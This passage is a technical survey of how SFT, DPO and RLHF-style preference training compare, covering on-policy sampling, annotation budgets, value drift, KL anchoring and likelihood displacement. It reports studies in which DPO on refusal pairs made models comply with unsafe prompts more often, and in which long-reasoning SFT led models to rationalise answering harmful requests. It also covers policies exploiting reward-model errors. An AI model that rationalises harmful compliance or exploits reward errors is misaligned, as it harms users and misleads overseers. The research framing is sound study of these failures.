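Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, ran the same comparison on two general instruction datasets. For AlpacaFarm, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each prompt and a reward model labelled the better one. For UltraFeedback, they started from a Mistral 7B model that had already been through SFT on GPT-3.5 conversations, and the pairs contained responses from several stronger models. In both cases, DPO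 raised the average score from a separate reward model much more than SFT on the chosen responses did. Having better responses to imitate therefore cannot explain the whole benefit of preference data.

SFT on chosen responses also did little to separate the two responses in a pair. It raised the probability of both, as in the ORPO pilot, and the difference between their log-probabilities on held-out pairs ended up close to zero. A first-order calculation shows why. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ raises the chosen response with weight $c_1$ and lowers the rejected one with weight $c_2$. The gap between their log-probabilities then changes by about

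$$\eta\, c_1\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) + \eta\, c_2\big(\|g_l\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

SFT sets $c_2$ to zero. If the two responses are similar, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is nearly as large as $\|g_w\|^2$, so an SFT step raises both log-probabilities by similar amounts and the gap between them grows only slightly. For example, suppose both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is 0.9. An SFT step with $c_1 = 1$ raises the chosen response's log-probability by $\eta$ and the rejected one's by $0.9\eta$, so the gap grows by $0.1\eta$. If $c_2$ is also 1, the chosen response's log-probability rises by only $0.1\eta$, but the rejected one's falls by $0.1\eta$. The gap then grows by $0.2\eta$, and the two log-probabilities no longer rise together.

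### Fresh samples and negative gradients

DPO adds the rejected response but still learns from a fixed dataset. RLHF goes further by training on responses the model has just written. Tajwar and colleagues treat these additions as separate ingredients. They call the first a negative gradient, which is any loss term that lowers the probability of particular responses, and the second on-policy sampling. A table of methods shows how the two combine.

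| | Fixed dataset | Responses sampled during training |
|---|---|---|
| Only raises the probability of good responses | SFT on chosen responses, best-of-N, reward-weighted regression | The same methods, repeated on new samples |
| Also lowers the probability of bad responses | DPO, IPO | PPO, REINFORCE, online DPO |

Best-of-N is rejection sampling that keeps one response out of N. Reward-weighted regression trains on all the responses but gives more weight to those with high rewards. IPO is a close relative of DPO, while PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms. Every method in the table uses some information about which responses are better, so we can compare the rows to see whether it matters how the loss uses that information.

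Tajwar and colleagues began with an artificial problem in which the prompt is a single token, the response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and a known formula gives the reward. The best responses were rare under the starting model in one version and common in the other. With a fixed dataset, IPO beat best-of-N in both versions. Adding a negative gradient to best-of-N, a term that lowers the probability of rejected responses, eliminated the difference. IPO's advantage over the best method without a negative gradient was smaller when good responses were already common. When the response was one token long and good responses were common, best-of-N did better than IPO.

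They then moved to language models, with rewards based on the length of the response, which let them measure the true reward exactly. They varied how recent the responses were by keeping 64 in each update and changing how many the model wrote at a time. When it wrote 64, every update used the current model's responses, but when it wrote 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a model that was three updates old.

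| Preferred responses | Effect of fresher samples | DPO compared with SFT on chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest, which are rare under the starting model | Faster learning and a better result | Much better |
| Those of average length, which are common | Little effect | About the same |
| The shortest, with preference pairs drawn mostly from very short responses | Larger benefit than in the first case | Much better |

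Both ingredients matter when the starting model rarely produces the best responses, but plain likelihood training is good enough if the model often produces them. According to Tajwar and colleagues, real preference data probably fits the first case, because people and AI judges tend to favour responses longer than those the model learned from. Part of DPO's advantage on real data may therefore come from moving the model towards longer answers, the same complication as in OpenAI's summaries.

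Fresh samples help a model learn to give good answers that are initially rare. Suppose a model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and a developer repeatedly samples four answers and trains on the best one. The good answer will appear among the four in 3.9% of cases, so a model that copies its training data exactly will give it 3.9% of the time. More passes over the same data cannot raise this figure. If the developer instead repeats the procedure with new samples from the trained model, the share rises to 15%, 47% and 92% over the next three rounds. A model that starts at 40% reaches 87% in the first round, so new samples add much less.

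The new samples need no new human judgements. In the language model experiments, a reward model scored them after training on the same preference pairs that DPO used.

The two ingredients also work together. Tajwar and colleagues had the model write several responses to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on pairs of them. When the goal was short responses, this online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than ordinary DPO, PPO or repeated supervised training. It had no such advantage when the goal was responses of average length, and Tajwar and colleagues do not claim that online DPO always beats PPO.

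Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers want to use each sample more than once. PPO, which limits the influence of samples that the current model would no longer generate, did as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N improved with two updates per sample, but too many updates kept the model close to its old answers.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a reward model or a formula judged the outputs. The evidence about mechanism is strong because the researchers could change one thing at a time, but there is weaker evidence about how much difference human readers would notice.

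### Removing one half of DPO

Researchers can also switch off one half of DPO, either the push towards the chosen response or the push away from the rejected one. Wang and colleagues found that the balance between the two changed during training, then tried switching off each in turn.

Wang and colleagues first removed the push away from rejected responses early in training. This left nearly SFT on the chosen responses, except that each example kept its DPO weight. The change lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate compared with standard DPO at the same point in training. Their second test removed the push towards chosen responses late in training, which also lowered the win rate. Both tests used Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Since they did not strengthen the remaining push to compensate, some of the drop may come from smaller updates.

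They then changed the balance gradually in a controlled version of DPO, which starts training with more weight on the chosen response and ends with more weight on pushing away the rejected one. The table gives win rates against an SFT model on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-5.5. The ranges cover several schedules other than the one they selected for their main results.

| Model | Standard DPO | Other schedules of controlled DPO |
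|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6% to 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 69.5% to 77.5% |

These gains seem to conflict with the first test. The schedule selected for Qwen3-1.7B uses only the chosen responses for the first 100 steps, but in the first test, removing the other half early made the model worse. The difference is probably due to timing. A model that trains only on chosen responses is behind at step 100 but may be a better starting point for the comparisons that follow, much as SFT is for preference training. The schedule also doubles the weight on the active half, so part of the gain may come from larger updates. The judge's scores are also not corrected for length.

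Wang and colleagues also tested whether DPO's behaviour depends on the source of its data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with online DPO, sampling two responses per prompt before each update and ranking them with a reward model. The roles of the two pushes changed over time much as they had with fixed pairs. But in PPO, the push away from low-reward tokens kept moving the model away from its final answers throughout training, which Wang and colleagues interpret as exploration. Online DPO and PPO both train on the model's own samples, so the source of the data cannot explain this difference by itself.

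The online model beat its SFT baseline 62.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for DPO on fixed pairs. Switching to the model's own samples therefore does not guarantee a better model than offline comparisons can produce. These results do not show that fixed data is better, because the experiments also differed in learning rate, number of examples and source of the labels, and the online figure comes from a single run.

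### Dividing an annotation budget

A developer with a fixed annotation budget has to decide how to divide it between demonstrations and preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. Each budget was split so that 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% went to demonstrations and the rest to preference pairs for DPO. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school maths.

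Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew, preference pairs gradually became more valuable. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, a model trained on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, did about as well as one trained on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. The pattern was similar with KTO, another preference method. On maths, however, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

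Preference training applied directly to pretrained models, without SFT, did little for small models on any task and helped larger ones more with style than with maths. With a total of 10,000 examples, using 1,000 as demonstrations for SFT greatly improved the maths results. Raghavendra and colleagues report gains of 15% to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from allocating less than a tenth of the budget to SFT.

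To see what had gone wrong, they read 50 answers to GSM8K problems from each of several models. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when prompted to work step by step. With DPO alone, the model showed some steps but still did not follow the required format. A small amount of SFT fixed this. DPO measures every change from the reference model, and a pretrained reference model rarely writes worked solutions, so the trained model has to move far from it before DPO can help. Lowering $\beta$, which permits larger departures from the reference model, improved the maths scores slightly.

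The comparison assumes that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, but their prices can differ. When GPT-4o produced the maths data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. At those prices, 10,000 demonstrations cost $23, while 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 preference labels cost $14. For human annotation, Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference label. They also simulated a range of price ratios and found that demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels.

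This evidence helps a developer decide what data to buy, but it is weaker evidence of why preference data works, because the demonstrations and the preference pairs often came from different datasets. In the summarisation task, the demonstrations were Reddit users' own summaries, in which OpenAI's labellers had already found weaknesses. Preference training may have done better partly because the chosen summaries in its data were better, and the main experiments did not test this by running SFT on those summaries. They also did not include models above 10 billion parameters or preference methods that sample new responses during training.

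### A thousand careful demonstrations

LIMA is the best-known evidence for doing without preference training. In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little instruction data to present it well.

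Human evaluators judged LIMA's answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, Bard's in 58% and GPT-4's in 43%. A thousand good demonstrations were thus enough for LIMA to compete with text-davinci-003, which had been trained with human feedback.

However, these figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so judges strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The models also differed in size, pretraining and instruction data, any of which could have mattered more than preference training. To show that comparisons add nothing, the researchers would have needed to give the same 65-billion-parameter model a preference stage and find no improvement. LIMA shows how well SFT can work with good data, and its success fits the budget study, where demonstrations were the best use of a budget of about 1,000 examples or fewer.

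### The stage that sets a model's stances

Preference training sometimes has little effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' answers to political and moral questions changed during SFT and preference training. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each at regular points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

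SFT quickly changed the model's answers on immigration, in a direction that depended on the dataset. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI models, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way: in the examples most relevant to the questions, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The datasets' creators had not set out to teach political stances, but cross-entropy trains a model to match the proportions in its data.

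Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform. The table shows the change in the share of supportive answers for three algorithms, including SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
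| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

SFT usually had the larger effect, but preference training sometimes moved stances considerably. The 18-point change on immigration under SimPO, for example, was larger than the 15-point change that SFT on Alpaca produced.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected the preference data caused the small changes. In most pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers differ in tone or length but take a similar position. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained Llama 3 3B twice, once with the supportive answers as chosen and once with the opposing answers as chosen.

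When the chosen answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 percentage points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO hardly changed it in either direction. The KL penalty was one reason, since weakening it allowed larger changes. PPO also learns only from answers that the model writes, so it may have had few examples of an unusual stance to reward. When the chosen answers opposed immigration, a position that the SFT model rarely took, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward that position.

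These experiments make the missing-comparison argument more precise. A pair of answers gives information only about how the two differ. If both answers to an immigration question are neutral and one is better written, preference training on that pair can teach the model to write better but cannot teach it anything about immigration. A trait set by SFT may therefore persist through preference training, even though suitable pairs could have changed it. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post in which Google DeepMind researcher Josh Engels and others found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

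### Does SFT only memorise?

Researchers have also tested whether SFT teaches skills that work on unfamiliar tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them under different rules. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, while SFT made it worse. They still found SFT useful as a first stage because it taught models to produce answers in a stable format, much as it did for DPO in the budget study.

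In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that failures like these may come from how the experiments were run. They point out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked reasoning, and that other studies trained only briefly, used solutions of uneven quality or started from weak models.

Ren and colleagues therefore varied these conditions one at a time. Their main dataset contains 20,480 maths problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, including its attempts, checks and corrections. A program confirmed that the final answers were correct. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on this data and tested them on maths, code, science and instruction following.

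After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved greatly on maths, gained little on code and science, and got worse at following instructions, which is the usual result. But when they trained it for eight passes, its scores on several unfamiliar tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Its answers became much longer early in training, then gradually shorter as the scores recovered. A researcher who stopped training during the dip would conclude that SFT does not generalise.

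The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen3-14B. The one-pass run used smaller batches, so it had the same number of updates as the eight-pass run on the full maths data.

| Training data | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long maths solutions, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
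| Long maths solutions, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Long solutions to a number game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

Repetition helped more than variety when the number of updates was fixed. Eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over the full set. Clear signs of overtraining appeared only when Ren and colleagues combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

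The most persuasive evidence for generalisation comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Although the game involves no science or programming, training on long solutions to it raised the science score by almost 9 points and the code score by about 6. The model had presumably learned habits such as checking a result and trying another approach. By contrast, training on the lower-quality maths solutions made the model worse on every test in the table.

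The results also depended on the starting model. With identical data, weaker models gained little or got worse, even at maths, and tended to write longer answers. Ren and colleagues think these models copied the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it. Stronger models answered harmful requests more often after training on long reasoning. Some produced reasoning that justified answering, for instance that a request was "for educational purposes". This increase was much smaller when the training solutions contained no reasoning.

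These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise. They leave open whether reinforcement learning would have generalised better from the same starting point, because Ren and colleagues did not run a matching reinforcement learning experiment. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed indirectly. The results were similar when DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, replaced Qwen3-32B as the source of solutions. SFT can pass on a skill that another model learned by trial and error, even if SFT alone would not have produced that skill.

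The dispute is a poor test of whether SFT suffers from a lack of comparisons, because reinforcement learning changes several things at once. In a typical setup, the model writes its own solutions, a program marks them right or wrong, and training lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Better generalisation could come from the marking or from training on the model's own text. Tajwar and colleagues' experiments show that each can help without the other. DPO on fixed pairs beat SFT on the same chosen responses even though neither used new samples, which suggests that the comparison helped. Supervised training on fresh samples also beat the same training on older ones, with no negative gradient in either case, which suggests that the source of the data matters too.

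Nobody in this debate has yet separated the two causes of generalisation to unfamiliar tasks, which are training on the model's own text and learning from its wrong answers. One way would be to have a model write solutions throughout training, run SFT on the correct ones, and compare the result with reinforcement learning on all of them. Both versions would train on their own text, so any remaining difference on new tasks would have to come from the wrong answers.

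## Why preference losses need an anchor

Probabilities add up to one, so a loss that lowers the probability of wrong answers must raise the probability of other outputs. A preference pair doesn't specify which ones. Developers use SFT to limit where the probability can go, either by penalising departures from the SFT model or by adding an SFT term, a cross-entropy loss on good responses, to the preference loss.

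### What the KL penalty is for

When OpenAI's researchers trained their summariser in 2020, they did not use the reward model's score alone. They used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the summaries that the policy writes, the second term is the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives it two purposes. It encourages the policy to explore and stops it from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. Splitting the logarithm shows where each effect comes from:

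$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \beta H(\pi_\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The entropy term favours varied outputs, and the other term favours outputs that the SFT model finds likely.

Suppose two good answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, and the SFT model gives each a probability of 0.5. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the first answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it gives the first 73% of the time and the second 27%.

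The anchor protects against reward model errors only up to a limit that depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a nonsense answer 3 higher than a good one, but the nonsense is $e^{40}$ times less likely under the SFT model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of nonsense by $e^{30}$, so the nonsense is still about 22,000 times less likely than the good answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is $e^{60}$, and the nonsense becomes $e^{20}$ times more likely than the good answer.

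RLHF computes this penalty on text the policy has just generated, so a policy that drifts towards strange outputs is penalised for them. DPO never samples from the policy, and its loss uses only the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two responses in each pair.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

For a given pair, the DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the earlier example, doubling the chosen response's probability and halving the rejected one's brings the loss to 0.626. The loss is also 0.626 if the chosen response becomes 1,000 times less likely and the rejected one 4,000 times less likely. In the second case, almost all of the two responses' probability has moved to other responses.

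Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) make this point more formally in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They compare the usual RLHF objective, whose penalty covers every possible response, with a version whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Both objectives lead to the same DPO loss.

Under the altered objective, the best policy gives every response in the dataset, even the chosen one, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it. Such a response is likely to exist when the dataset has two responses to a prompt and the model could write countless others. If $t$ is the factor by which a response's probability has changed, that response adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t \log t$ to the penalty, and $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$. As long as $t$ is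 above that point, moving probability to the unpenalised response lowers the penalty without reducing the reward.

This shows what the loss allows, not necessarily where training ends up. Pipano and colleagues propose replacing $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest when $t$ is 1. The resulting loss looks like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and that $\beta$ rises as the response becomes less likely. They report that probabilities fall less with this loss and that its results are competitive with DPO's.

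### One labelled pair and three responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with only three possible responses, a, b and c. The dataset contains one pair, in which a is preferred to b. Response c is bad and appears in no pair. Because the reference model gives a and b the same probability, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

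which is zero whenever b has no probability and a has some.

| | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| A policy with zero DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO plus a term that raises $\log \pi(a)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The policy in the third row minimizes the DPO loss but is worse than the reference model. Infinitely many other policies also minimize it, including one with probabilities of 0.01, 0 and 0.99 and the ideal one, with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. Adding the log-probability of *a* to the objective makes the ideal policy the only solution.

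However, training might have found that solution anyway. If each response has its own logit, a DPO step raises the logit of a, lowers the logit of b by the same amount and leaves c alone. Shifting the logits of a and b by 1 changes the probabilities of a, b and c from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 to 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, and further steps move nearly all the probability to a. The probability of c can rise only if something links its logit to those of a and b, as shared parameters do in a real network.

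### Likelihood displacement

Several groups have found that chosen responses lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training, even though the preference loss has also fallen. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as the same answer worded differently. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

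Some displacement is expected after SFT. If SFT has found the policy with the highest average log-likelihood for the chosen responses, any later change can only lower that average. More precisely, if the chosen responses are distributed like the reference model's own outputs, their average log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites researchers who concluded from a similar argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That conclusion is too strong, since real chosen responses rarely match the reference model's distribution. The argument also can't fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues saw it in pretrained models that had not been through SFT.

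Their simplest experiment asked models to answer with a single token whether they would say a given statement. After a short round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Chosen and rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
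| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless, since the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. When the chosen and rejected tokens were similar, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. This did not last in the OLMo runs, where "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps, but almost all the probability was on variants of "no" by step 25. The experiment shows that DPO can favour the opposite answer, but a model partway through training may look worse than the finished one.

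Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model computes logits. The model encodes the text so far as a hidden vector $h$, and the logit of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_z$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points that way, even if the token appears in no preference pair. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common.

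Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, one for how strongly the word expresses disagreement and one for how plain it is. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 1). Its first number is negative because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement, so the difference points away from disagreement. Adding this difference to $h$ raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 1.25.

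| | Start | After 1 move | After 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

"No" starts out twice as likely as "Never" and ends up 24 times as likely, so the DPO loss falls at each move. But "Yes" is now the most likely answer. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one prompt with single-token answers, the chosen token can never lose probability if only the token vectors change and the hidden vector $h$ stays fixed. The chosen token's loss of probability comes from training $h$, which all the tokens share.

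For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors at each position of the chosen response and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. They trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen for their scores. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses fell, and in low-scoring groups they became more likely. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording differs, did not predict displacement.

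### Training models to refuse, and getting the opposite

Razin and colleagues then tested displacement in a setting where it could do harm. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties.

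For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data favoured compliance over refusal. Training separately on pairs of two compliant responses had the same effect, so the likely cause is that the two responses in each pair are similar, whether they refuse or comply.

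Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the fall, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. That left about 18 pairs, most of which presumably contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. A separate dataset of human-labelled refusals and compliant answers also caused no displacement, although the researchers trained on it with a learning rate one fifth as high.

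The fall was this large partly because they deliberately chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. They also point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. An SFT term therefore matters most when the two responses in a pair are similar and the other responses the model could give are dangerous.

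### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identified another way for chosen responses to lose probability, called the squeezing effect, in their work on learning dynamics. When training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely, nearly all the other responses also lose probability, and the response that was already most likely gains it.

This happens because the softmax gradient here has the opposite sign from an SFT step. Every logit except the rejected token's rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains most. The table shows a step of size 1 against an unlikely token, D, and the same step against the most likely token, A.

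| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point, but it lowers B's by five and C's by three, and all of that probability goes to A. The step against A raises the probability of every alternative. This is one reason to train on the model's own samples, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues, because a rejected response that the model has just written is less likely to have a low probability.

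DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where the two responses first differ, their tokens compete for the same position, so the two pushes cancel for every other token. After that, each token of the rejected response follows text that the chosen response does not contain, so no upward push offsets the downward one. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, the downward push also affects its predictions elsewhere.

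*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing. Separating them is more useful, because displacement is the fall in the chosen response's likelihood and squeezing is one possible cause. In the "No" and "Never" example, the probability went to an answer that had been unlikely, which squeezing would not predict. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative" that the model already rates as unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push against the rejected response can be disproportionately large.

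DPO can make the chosen responses much less likely in small models. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M with DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35, so the log-probability margin between the two still grew by 14.45. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's top-ranked output rose by 5.85.

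*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* also proposes running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are more probable when DPO begins. It reports that other responses then lose probability more slowly. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, but it did not help the chosen responses, which fell by 12.20. Their own method weakens the push against a rejected response once its tokens have become unlikely. With it, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.17 to 1.30, and the margin grew by about 8.5 to 8.9. This method can therefore keep chosen responses likely without an SFT term.

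### A policy for the least favourable reward

Liu and colleagues derive the SFT term from uncertainty about the reward. A finite set of preference pairs never determines the reward completely, and in the three-response example it contains no information about c. A reward model may give c a high score by accident, and a policy trained on that reward model will then produce c. They therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward that is still plausible given the labels:

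$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \; \Big\{ \eta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$ is the reward model's usual loss on the preference pairs, and every term is an average over prompts. The inner minimisation finds a reward that scores the policy poorly relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ rises if that reward contradicts the labels. A larger $\eta$ allows a worse fit. The formula needs a baseline because Bradley-Terry data determine only differences between rewards. If the baseline always gives a, the least favourable reward can score c far below a without fitting the one label any worse, so a policy that produces c scores poorly.

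Solving this directly would require a new search over rewards for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues first swap the maximum and the minimum, which under certain conditions leaves the solution unchanged. The inner problem is then the RLHF objective for a fixed reward. Its solution $\pi_r$ is the reference model reweighted by reward, and the value at that solution is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$. What remains is a search over rewards alone:

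$$\min_{r} \; \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-r(x,y') + \beta \log Z_r(x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

Next, they write the reward in terms of its best policy, as in DPO, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_r$. The two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contributes only a constant to the first part. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the model in training gives

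$$\min_{\theta} \; \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)$$

The first part is an SFT loss on responses from the baseline. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, as in the paper's experiments, the result is DPO plus cross-entropy on the chosen responses. The method is called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

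The SFT term would have driven the probability of c to zero even if c had been the best of the three responses, because no pair contained c.

### Why a larger KL weight is no substitute

A developer who worries about drift could simply raise $\beta$. But the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad w = \beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

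where $h$ is the log-ratio to the reference model. Since $\beta$ appears only in the weight $w$, changing it makes the update for that pair larger or smaller but leaves its direction the same.

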